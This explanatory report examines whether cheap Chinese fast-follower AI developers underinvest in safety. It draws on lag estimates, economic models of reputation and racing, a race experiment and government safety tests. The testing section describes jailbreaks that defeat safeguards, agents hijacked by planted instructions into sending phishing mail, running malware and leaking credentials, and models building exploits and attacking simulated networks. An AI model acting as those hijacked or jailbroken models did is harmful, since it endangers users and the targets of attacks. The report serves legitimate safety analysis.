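# Do low-cost fast-follower AI developers underinvest in safety?

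## What is a low-cost fast follower, and what counts as underinvesting in safety?

A fast follower is a firm that reproduces a leader's product soon after it appears. A low-cost follower is a fast follower whose main selling point is a lower price or a lower cost of development. In artificial intelligence, the product is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that its developer sets by training it on text and other data. The leading laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make the most capable models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three companies, while dozens of Chinese firms produce competitive models.

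Capable models can do harm, for instance by helping an attacker break into a company's network, and developers spend money to find and reduce such dangers. A follower that copies a leading model's abilities but skips that work releases the same abilities with less protection. Do low-cost followers do less safety work than they should? If so, is low cost the reason, or something else these firms have in common?

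### Late, cheap and Chinese

Commentators often treat Chinese developers, low-cost developers and developers who are behind as the same firms. The three groups overlap heavily, but we need to look at firms that belong to only one or two of them to tell whether nationality, low costs or being behind explains any underinvestment in safety.

Four Chinese companies fit all three descriptions: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models) and MiniMax. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai work under tight limits on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

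Alibaba is also Chinese and behind the leading developers, and it lets anyone download many of its Qwen models for free, but it is not poor. Meinhardt and colleagues class it with the American technology giants because its cloud business can support a whole family of models. Meta and xAI are American, well funded and also behind, though not by much. In Epoch AI's published scores, Meta's Muse Spark matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 reached that level, and xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 about three months after o3 came out. Mistral, a smaller French company, had the only non-Chinese model besides OpenAI's among the 25 top-scoring open models that Meinhardt and colleagues listed in December 2025.

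| Developer | Home | Behind the leaders? | Cheap to users? | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | China | Yes | Yes | Tight |
| Alibaba | China | Yes | Yes | Ample |
| Meta, xAI | US | Yes, slightly | Not the main selling point | Ample |
| Mistral | France | Yes | Partly, through free downloads | Smaller |

"Cheap" can mean a low price to the user, a low cost of building the model, or a developer with little money. The price advantage depends heavily on which models are compared. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on hacking tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the average cost of a solved task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The advantage nearly disappeared when the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI,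 2026), compared the same DeepSeek model with GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's own budget product. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a figure it marks as speculative, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴. Grok 4 used over a hundred times as much computation, although the models were released less than five months apart and scored within a point of each other. So a firm can be a follower without building its models at low cost. Low prices also don't always come from pressure on a firm's margins. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model.

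### How far behind the followers are

The size of the lag matters for safety because it determines how long defenders have to prepare before an ability spreads and how long a follower has to learn from what went wrong with the leaders' models.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from school testing, which gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models. The lag is the distance in time between the lines. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260,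 so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times higher.

DeepSeek's own published results imply a lag of only about two months. The estimates differ because they rely on different tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent. That is compatible with a lag of many months, because scores near the top of an old test have little room to differ.

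Newer measurements mostly give shorter lags. In July, CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model OpenAI had released six months before it. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 for the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The most recent figure, 93 days on 3 December, is shorter still. It comes from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measures the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because it increases by a day for every day the developer releases nothing new. Moonshot, a Chinese firm, followed more quickly than Amazon, whose Ergo, the best American open-weight model,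 was 175 days behind at release.

Raschka's method tends to underestimate the lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models arrive in jumps, so measuring from the next leading model above or below the follower's score misjudges the time. Raschka uses the one above, so the count starts too late. The lag also varies by field. In hacking, where the danger is clearest, two estimates roughly agree on a worryingly short lag. UK AISI measured four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in 2025, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives six to seven months for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

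All these figures compare public releases. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of how Chinese developers keep pace, estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, the gap between the two groups' in-house models is larger than the public lag. Part of the followers' capability comes from the leaders. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese firms develop themselves from what they derive from the United States, for example by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A reasonable working figure for late 2026 is three to seven months between public releases. The government's eight months is an estimate for one model in the spring.

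### What safety practice includes

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce harm from its models. It starts with risk testing, in which staff or outside experts try to find out before release whether the model can, for example, help make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Security protects the model's weights from theft and the company's systems from intrusion. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing dangerous capabilities and for what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold. Disclosure means telling outsiders what the tests found, and incident response is what the developer does after something goes wrong.

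Developers lose some of these tools when they release a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. UK AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, and that anyone who has the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Developers that release weights therefore have to rely more on testing before release.

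Comparisons between countries can mislead because "safety" doesn't always mean the same thing. Graylin and colleagues heard from contacts close to China's regulators that in practice the word there means security and control of information, including whether a model's answers avoid politically sensitive topics. A Chinese developer may spend heavily on that and have little to report under the headings above. This report does not count political filtering as safety practice, though filtering draws on the same staff and money.

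### Three yardsticks for underinvestment

To say that a firm spends too little is to compare its spending with some standard, and writers on AI use at least three.

The peer yardstick compares a follower's safety work with that of the leading developers. It is the easiest yardstick for outsiders to apply, because they can compare published frameworks and test reports, but it is a poor guide to how much safety work is enough. The leaders may be doing too little themselves, and a follower can get the same protection for less money by using methods the leaders paid to invent.

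The risk yardstick compares a firm's safety investment with what its own model requires, given what the model can do and how the firm releases it. A model behind the frontier can still require substantial safety work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found Moonshot's model well below the frontier. It never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the strongest models managed it in 20 on average. Yet in one of ten runs it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, but a model that can do this still needs serious testing.

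In the strict sense, a developer underinvests in safety when it spends less than would be best for society, counting harm to everyone and not only to the firm. Suppose a developer spends *s* on safety and the expected harm from its model is *H*(*s*), which falls as *s* rises, but by less and less. The best amount for society minimises *s* + *H*(*s*). If the firm bears only a share λ of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, it does best for itself by minimising *s* + λ*H*(*s*), so it stops spending earlier. As an invented example, suppose harm is inversely proportional to spending, so that *H*(*s*) = *A*/*s*, where *A* is a constant. The best amount for society is then √*A*, and the firm chooses √(λ*A*). A firm that bears a quarter of the harm would therefore spend half the amount that is best for society.

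This calculation also applies to leaders, so a leader that bears a quarter of the harm from its models underinvests too. The question about low-cost followers is whether they bear a smaller share λ than leaders do, or have budgets so tight that they cannot spend even the amount that would serve their own interest. Nobody has measured *H* for an AI model, so the available evidence is mostly about the other two yardsticks.

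A follower can fail one yardstick and pass another. A developer that trails by seven months, offers its model only through its own monitored servers and spends a twentieth of what Anthropic spends on safety would fail the peer yardstick badly. But it may well do all that its model requires, particularly if stronger models have been in public use for half a year without serious trouble. A developer that devotes the same share of its budget to safety as the leaders do, then publishes the weights of a model that can attack networks, would compare well with its peers but may still do less than the risk requires. A follower can even do better than the leaders by the social yardstick, if some of what the leaders spend brings little protection, or if a long delay would keep a useful cheap model from people who cannot afford another.

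### How generic drugs work

The drug industry has had low-cost followers for decades. A company that invents a drug must show in clinical trials that it is safe and effective, and patents then protect it from copies for some years. Other companies can sell copies, called generic drugs, once patents and legal exclusivity allow.

Before 1984, an American firm that wanted to copy a modern drug generally had to prove safety and effectiveness again, which made many drugs not worth copying. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act, let copiers reach the market faster by relying on the original drug's trials. They had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their product was bioequivalent to the original and had the same active ingredient, strength and form. In exchange, inventors got back part of the patent time they lost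 while waiting for approval.

Bioequivalence means that the copy delivers nearly the same amount of the active ingredient to the body as the original, at nearly the same rate. In the usual test, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the original on one occasion and the copy on another, and researchers draw blood at intervals to compare total exposure to the drug over time and its peak concentration. For both measures, the entire 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original (the range of values that the data leave plausible) must lie between 80% and 125%. A copy that averages 90% of the original passes if its interval runs from 82% to 99% and fails if it runs from 78% to 104%. The rule therefore does not allow a maker to leave out a fifth of the ingredient.

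This test examines a sample of the product at one time. Good manufacturing practice, the legal rules for how firms make, test and document drugs, protects the patient who takes a tablet from a batch made five years later. The rules cover clean equipment, checks on raw materials, tests on each batch and data integrity, which means that test and production records must be complete, original and truthful. FDA inspectors visit factories to check that firms comply. The rules apply to inventors and copiers alike, and following them costs money every day.

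Generic drugs are an informative comparison because their makers, like fast-follower AI developers, sell cheap copies whose quality buyers cannot see. A pharmacist can see the price of a tablet but not the factory's records. A company that rents an AI model can look up its price and benchmark scores, but it cannot see how hard the developer looked for dangerous abilities or how well it guards its systems. Benchmarks serve roughly the same purpose for AI as the bioequivalence test does for drugs, but without the force of law, and the gap between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight shows how much the result depends on who picks the test. The drug industry also has a long record, which AI still largely lacks, of what copiers did when buyers could not check quality and what regulators tried in response. The comparison has considerable limits, which are easier to judge after looking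 at that record.

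## Why would a low-cost follower spend less on safety, and why might it not?

Buyers of generic drugs and AI models pay for a quality they cannot check. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, and their theory gives several reasons why a low-cost follower would spend less on safety than a leading laboratory. It also identifies conditions under which a follower would do the safety work anyway, and some followers may meet them.

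### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated the problem with used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound but the buyer does not, so sound cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price. Owners of sound cars then prefer to keep them, the average quality of cars for sale falls, and buyers offer less.

In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner sells only if the price is at least as high as the car's quality, and buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with quality between 0 and 1. These average 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the cars still on offer are always worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars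 are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

The market for AI models is unlikely to vanish in this way, because buyers can compare models on price and ability. But safety testing may disappear, because buyers can't compare it. A developer that spends two months testing for dangerous abilities has to recover the cost, and a customer who can't tell thorough testing from a quick check has no reason to pay more for it.

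Akerlof also describes a free-riding problem. When buyers judge a seller by the average of a group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group rather than to the seller who provided it. If companies think of Chinese open-weight models as a single category, extra testing by Moonshot also improves the reputation of Z.ai and MiniMax, and they share the damage if Moonshot skimps. Each firm's share shrinks as the group grows. If buyers spread the blame evenly, a laboratory in a group of three leaders would bear a third of the damage that its failure did to the group's reputation, while one in a group of thirty followers would bear about 3%.

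This argument is weaker when buyers know whose model they are using. Developers put names on their models, and government testers publish results by name. But many firms can build products on a downloaded model, and their customers may not know who trained it.

### What a firm stands to lose

A developer that wants repeat customers risks losing future sales if it disappoints them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat business is enough to keep quality up without courts or regulators. They assumed that once a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never trust the firm again.

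Even if customers leave a firm that cheats on quality, a firm in a fully competitive market always cheats. Competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product, as it has for many generic drugs, so an honest firm has no future profit to lose when its customers leave. Cheating brings at least a one-time gain. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can check, so nobody makes the better product.

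Klein and Leffler's solution is for the firm to charge a price above cost. The firm loses the extra profit if it cheats, so it stays honest as long as that profit is worth more than the gain from cheating. Money spent on assets the firm cannot resell, such as a brand, has the same effect.

Suppose a firm saves *s* by skimping on safety. Outsiders discover this with probability *d*, and if they do, the firm loses future profits worth *V* today. The firm keeps up its safety work only if *s* is at most *d* × *V*. The numbers below are invented.

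| Firm | Saving *s* | Chance of discovery *d* | Future profit *V* | Expected loss *dV* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Does the work |
| Follower | 3 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | Skimps |
| Follower, better detection | 3 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Does the work |
| Follower, cheaper methods | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | Does the work |

The leader and the follower in the first two rows face the same costs and scrutiny. They behave differently only because the follower has less future profit to protect. More outside scrutiny can change the follower's choice. It complies once the chance of discovery passes 15%, compared with 3% for the leader. A regulator might provide that scrutiny, although in some models weak regulation backfires.

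*V* depends on the margin between price and cost, so a firm with very low costs can charge low prices without having a small *V*. Open weights are a clearer threat to *V* than low prices are. Anyone with the hardware can run a downloaded model and sell access to it, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the model and leaves the developer little profit to lose.

A developer that spent heavily on training needs customers to trust it for years to recover the money, so it has more to lose from a safety failure than one that trained a similar model with a hundredth of the computation. Future profits are also worth less to a firm with tight finances. A profit of $10 a year, continuing indefinitely, is worth $100 today at an interest rate of 10%, but only $50 to a firm that has to raise money at 20%. And a small firm can never lose more than it is worth, however much damage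 its model does.

Expected growth gives a low-cost follower a reason to spend more on safety. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller profit margin to keep its quality promises, because most of its profits lie in the future. A young company that hopes to sell to banks and hospitals in five years may protect its reputation more carefully than its current sales would suggest.

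If low cost leads followers to skimp on safety, Chinese developers should differ in how much safety work they do. Alibaba has a large cloud business that a scandal could hurt, so it should do more than MiniMax or Z.ai, which face the same government and sell in the same market. If it doesn't, nationality or being behind is a better explanation than low cost. DeepSeek is a weak test because Klein and Leffler assume a firm that maximises profit, and DeepSeek reportedly has no conventional business model.

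The reputation argument has a serious gap for AI safety, because customers punish a seller for harm to themselves. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the attacker has no reason to leave the developer, and the hospital, which isn't a customer, has no business to withdraw. For this kind of harm, *d* × *V* may be close to zero for leaders and followers alike, unless journalists, courts or governments hold the developer responsible.

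### Racing with rivals

How much a firm loses by being cautious also depends on what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

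Suppose first that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, it chooses a safety level of *x* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* measures how much a team minds losing. An *e* of 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Weaker teams choose less safety because they have no other way to win. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2.

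Yet the weaker team still loses this race, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can do harm. A weak team's carelessness therefore matters only when all the other teams are even weaker. That assumption may fit a race toward one decisive invention, but it doesn't fit a market in which the follower still releases its model a few months later.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1 a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas give a 33% risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. AI developers are probably nearer to the public case, since they publish benchmark scores. A fast follower may therefore reduce safety at the leading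 laboratories as well as in its own products, because a shorter lead gives the leader less time for caution.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for companies to slow AI development to let safety research catch up, and the heads of other American developers soon supported the idea. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In the model, each firm chooses how fast to advance. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

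A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping level with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the rate of disaster is lower than that, both firms gain by racing and cannot sustain a slower pace. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, so it gains by slowing down alone only when the rate of disaster exceeds this higher limit. Between the two limits, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

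In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with pacing, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. This adds no danger because they assume that only the most advanced AI model creates risk. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built in-house, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. But their safety threshold rises by itself, so we can't use their analysis to predict how much either firm would spend on safety.

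Free-riding also occurs in these models because the laboratories share risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all of them, but that each laboratory counts only its own loss. Each laboratory's share of the industry's loss is again λ, which is one third if there are three equal laboratories. None of them counts the harm to the public.

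Gan compares three laboratories when they race and when they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest. Moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes them 18 months when they race and 69 months under the rule. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, competition for the commercial prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk and free-riding for the rest. If the chance is 25%, competition accounts for 44%. These numbers are illustrative, and Gan holds safety effort fixed, so the results concern speed and not safety budgets.

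A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. From those two figures, Gan calculates that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share, and the estimate is sensitive to the inputs. In a simpler version of the calculation, with twelve months to catch up, a four-month lag implies 94% and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

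Gan's model also assumes, without evidence, that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. In the model, the follower gets most of its new capability from the leader but no safety knowledge, although we would like to know whether safety spreads along with capability. When both countries pause for 36 months, the risk of catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6% if the follower instead matches the leader's safety research.

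### An experiment with 338 players

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run an imaginary company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

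Anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups, so people did respond to risk when the difference was large.

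The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their hypotheses failed. The better-supported finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high. In fuller models, they were still 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe. In another model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players leaned toward Unsafe anyway.

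The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is much weaker. The result depends on which other factors the statistical model includes. In a simple model, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe (a coefficient of +0.106, not significant). The sign reverses when the model lets the effect of position vary with the previous moves (−0.238, not significant), and the effect just reaches significance when the model also includes each player's first move (−0.296, *p* = 0.048). That last figure applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the same model implies that being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

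The rules of the game make a player's position hard to interpret. Both players play the same number of rounds and Unsafe moves them further, so a player can only be behind by having chosen Unsafe less often than the opponent. Trailing players are therefore the more cautious ones, and their caution may hide any pressure they feel to catch up. Winners choosing Unsafe more often on average than losers is also uninformative, because a player can only win outright by doing so.

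The game also differs from AI development in who bears the risk. A losing player never faced the setback, so someone far behind could choose Unsafe without penalty, and no one's choices harmed bystanders. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and found no common response to being ahead or behind, though some models lost track of the state of play even when they could recite the rules. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that people cut corners when a rival does, but very little to the idea that followers cut corners because they are behind.

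### Why a follower might do enough

Under the inequality, a follower could still do the safety work if that work became cheaper for the follower, if its model required less of it, or if its customers insisted on it.

Leading laboratories publish safety research, test results and safety frameworks, which a follower can read for free. The leader paid for the failed attempts as well as the method that worked, while the follower pays only to apply that method. In the last row of the table, this cuts the cost of safety from 3 to 0.8, and the follower does the work even though it has little to lose and few people are watching. It spends about a quarter of what the leader spends and may get similar protection. A follower some months behind can also see which of the leader's safeguards failed in use and skip them.

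Copying safeguards benefits society because companies don't each have to invent the same filter. But it also lets firms free-ride on each other's research. A firm that invents a better safeguard pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with its competitors, so all firms, including the leaders, have reason to invent fewer safeguards than would be best for society.

A follower can read published safety methods for free, but using them still costs money. Each new model needs its own tests, which take staff and computing power that a developer on a tight budget would rather use to improve capability. A leader may also keep the details of its filters secret, because publishing them would help people evade the filters. Methods that depend on controlling access don't work for a follower that releases its weights, so copying should help most when a follower runs its model on its own servers.

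Copying could even slow the race. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, if each one published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan points out that real releases are late and incomplete. Today's followers may copy too slowly to remove the leaders' advantage from being first, but quickly enough to make them hurry.

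A less capable model may also need less safety work. In the earlier example, the best safety spending was √*A*, so a model with a quarter of the potential for harm warrants half the spending. Fudenberg and Koh take this to an extreme by assuming that only the frontier creates risk. Gan's follower likewise poses no risk until it can automate machine-learning engineering. Defenders of open models can argue that a weaker model adds little danger because an attacker who wants the strongest tool will use a leader's model.

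That argument holds only if the attacker can use the leader's model, but a leading laboratory can close an attacker's account. An attacker who wants to avoid being watched would look for the best model available without such controls, which may well be a follower's new open-weight release. The follower's lag is also temporary, and a delay of a few months reduces harm only if defenders use it, for example to fix the flaws that the leaders' models have found. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network even though it was well below the frontier at the time.

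Customers are the remaining source of pressure. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* extends Klein and Leffler's argument to a market without repeat business. If some buyers can observe quality, a firm that sells everyone the same product has to satisfy them, and careless buyers benefit too. In the example, suppose careful customers bring in a fifth of the follower's future profit of 20 and leave as soon as it skimps. The follower would lose 4 to save 3, so it does the safety work. If instead every buyer notices flaws only some of the time, the firm still risks losing those who notice.

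Large companies are the customers most likely to demand safety from a developer. A bank that wants to offer a model to its customers can ask for test reports, send in its own security team and write penalties into the contract. A follower that hopes to win such contracts has a commercial reason to do safety work, even if its other users care only about price.

How much careful buyers improve a developer's safety depends on what they ask for. A bank will ask whether a model leaks its data or gives its customers bad advice, because it would pay for those failures, but it has little reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. A developer can also sell banks a closely monitored service while publishing the same model's weights for everyone else. A company that runs the downloaded weights itself may never sign a contract with the developer, so the developer loses no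 revenue if that company is dissatisfied.

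## Do low-cost followers' models do worse in independent safety tests?

Outsiders can test a developer's finished models even though they can't see its safety budget. Government institutes, security companies and research groups have tested the Chinese followers' models since 2025, and most of them found weaker safeguards than on American models. The gap varies widely with the model, the kind of request and whether the provider's own filters are running.

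### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). One test used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of presenting requests to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

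CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. In a simulated workplace, agents built on R1-0528 followed the planted instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

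These differences are too large to result from an unlucky choice of test questions. But the 94% figure applies to one jailbreaking technique, and it doesn't measure how often DeepSeek's models help people who ask outright for something harmful.

### Refusing requests but doing the work

The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, ten months later, were mixed. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. They sent the requests as written, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. When the testers used software to search for new hijacking attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models,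 but fewer than the American closed models.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models.

GLM-5.2 had evidently learned to refuse requests that state a criminal purpose, but not requests for the same kind of work that state no purpose. A developer could therefore report a very high refusal rate for a model that still builds attacks when asked.

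Refusal rates have other weaknesses as a measure of safety. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score but is no use to security staff, who build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar argument for its next model, GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Refusal rates also don't measure whether the answers were correct. CAISI's biology test graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counted against a model as much as a detailed correct one.

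The British government's testers at UK AISI also met little resistance from followers' models, and described their hacking tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a compiled program functions, but did so inconsistently.

### How weak safeguards and ability combine

Kimi K3's safeguards were weak too. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026 found that they did not stop the model from attempting exploit development or offensive hacking. But Kimi K3 was much less capable than the leaders' models. In the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%.

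The testers turned off the American providers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers of those companies use the models with the filters on, so the test understates how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker compared with the American models.

An attacker's chance of success is roughly the chance that the model helps, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it does. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one run out of ten, and its safeguards did not block it. The best closed model completed it in seven out of ten. If the closed model's safeguards blocked six of every seven attempts, its users would succeed 10% of the time, the same rate as Kimi K3's users. If they blocked more than that, an attacker would do better with Kimi K3, even though it is a much weaker model.

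A low price also makes a weak model more useful to an attacker, who can afford to try more times. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

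These calculations are crude. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to above 40%. The simulation also doesn't penalize setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first few failed attacks and block the rest. And repeated attempts don't help if the model can't do the task at all. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, so its weak safeguards added nothing to that danger.

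Weak safeguards matter more in more capable models. They are also harder to fix once a model's weights are public, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, a month after Kimi K3, and its abilities were much closer to the leaders'. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for security work.

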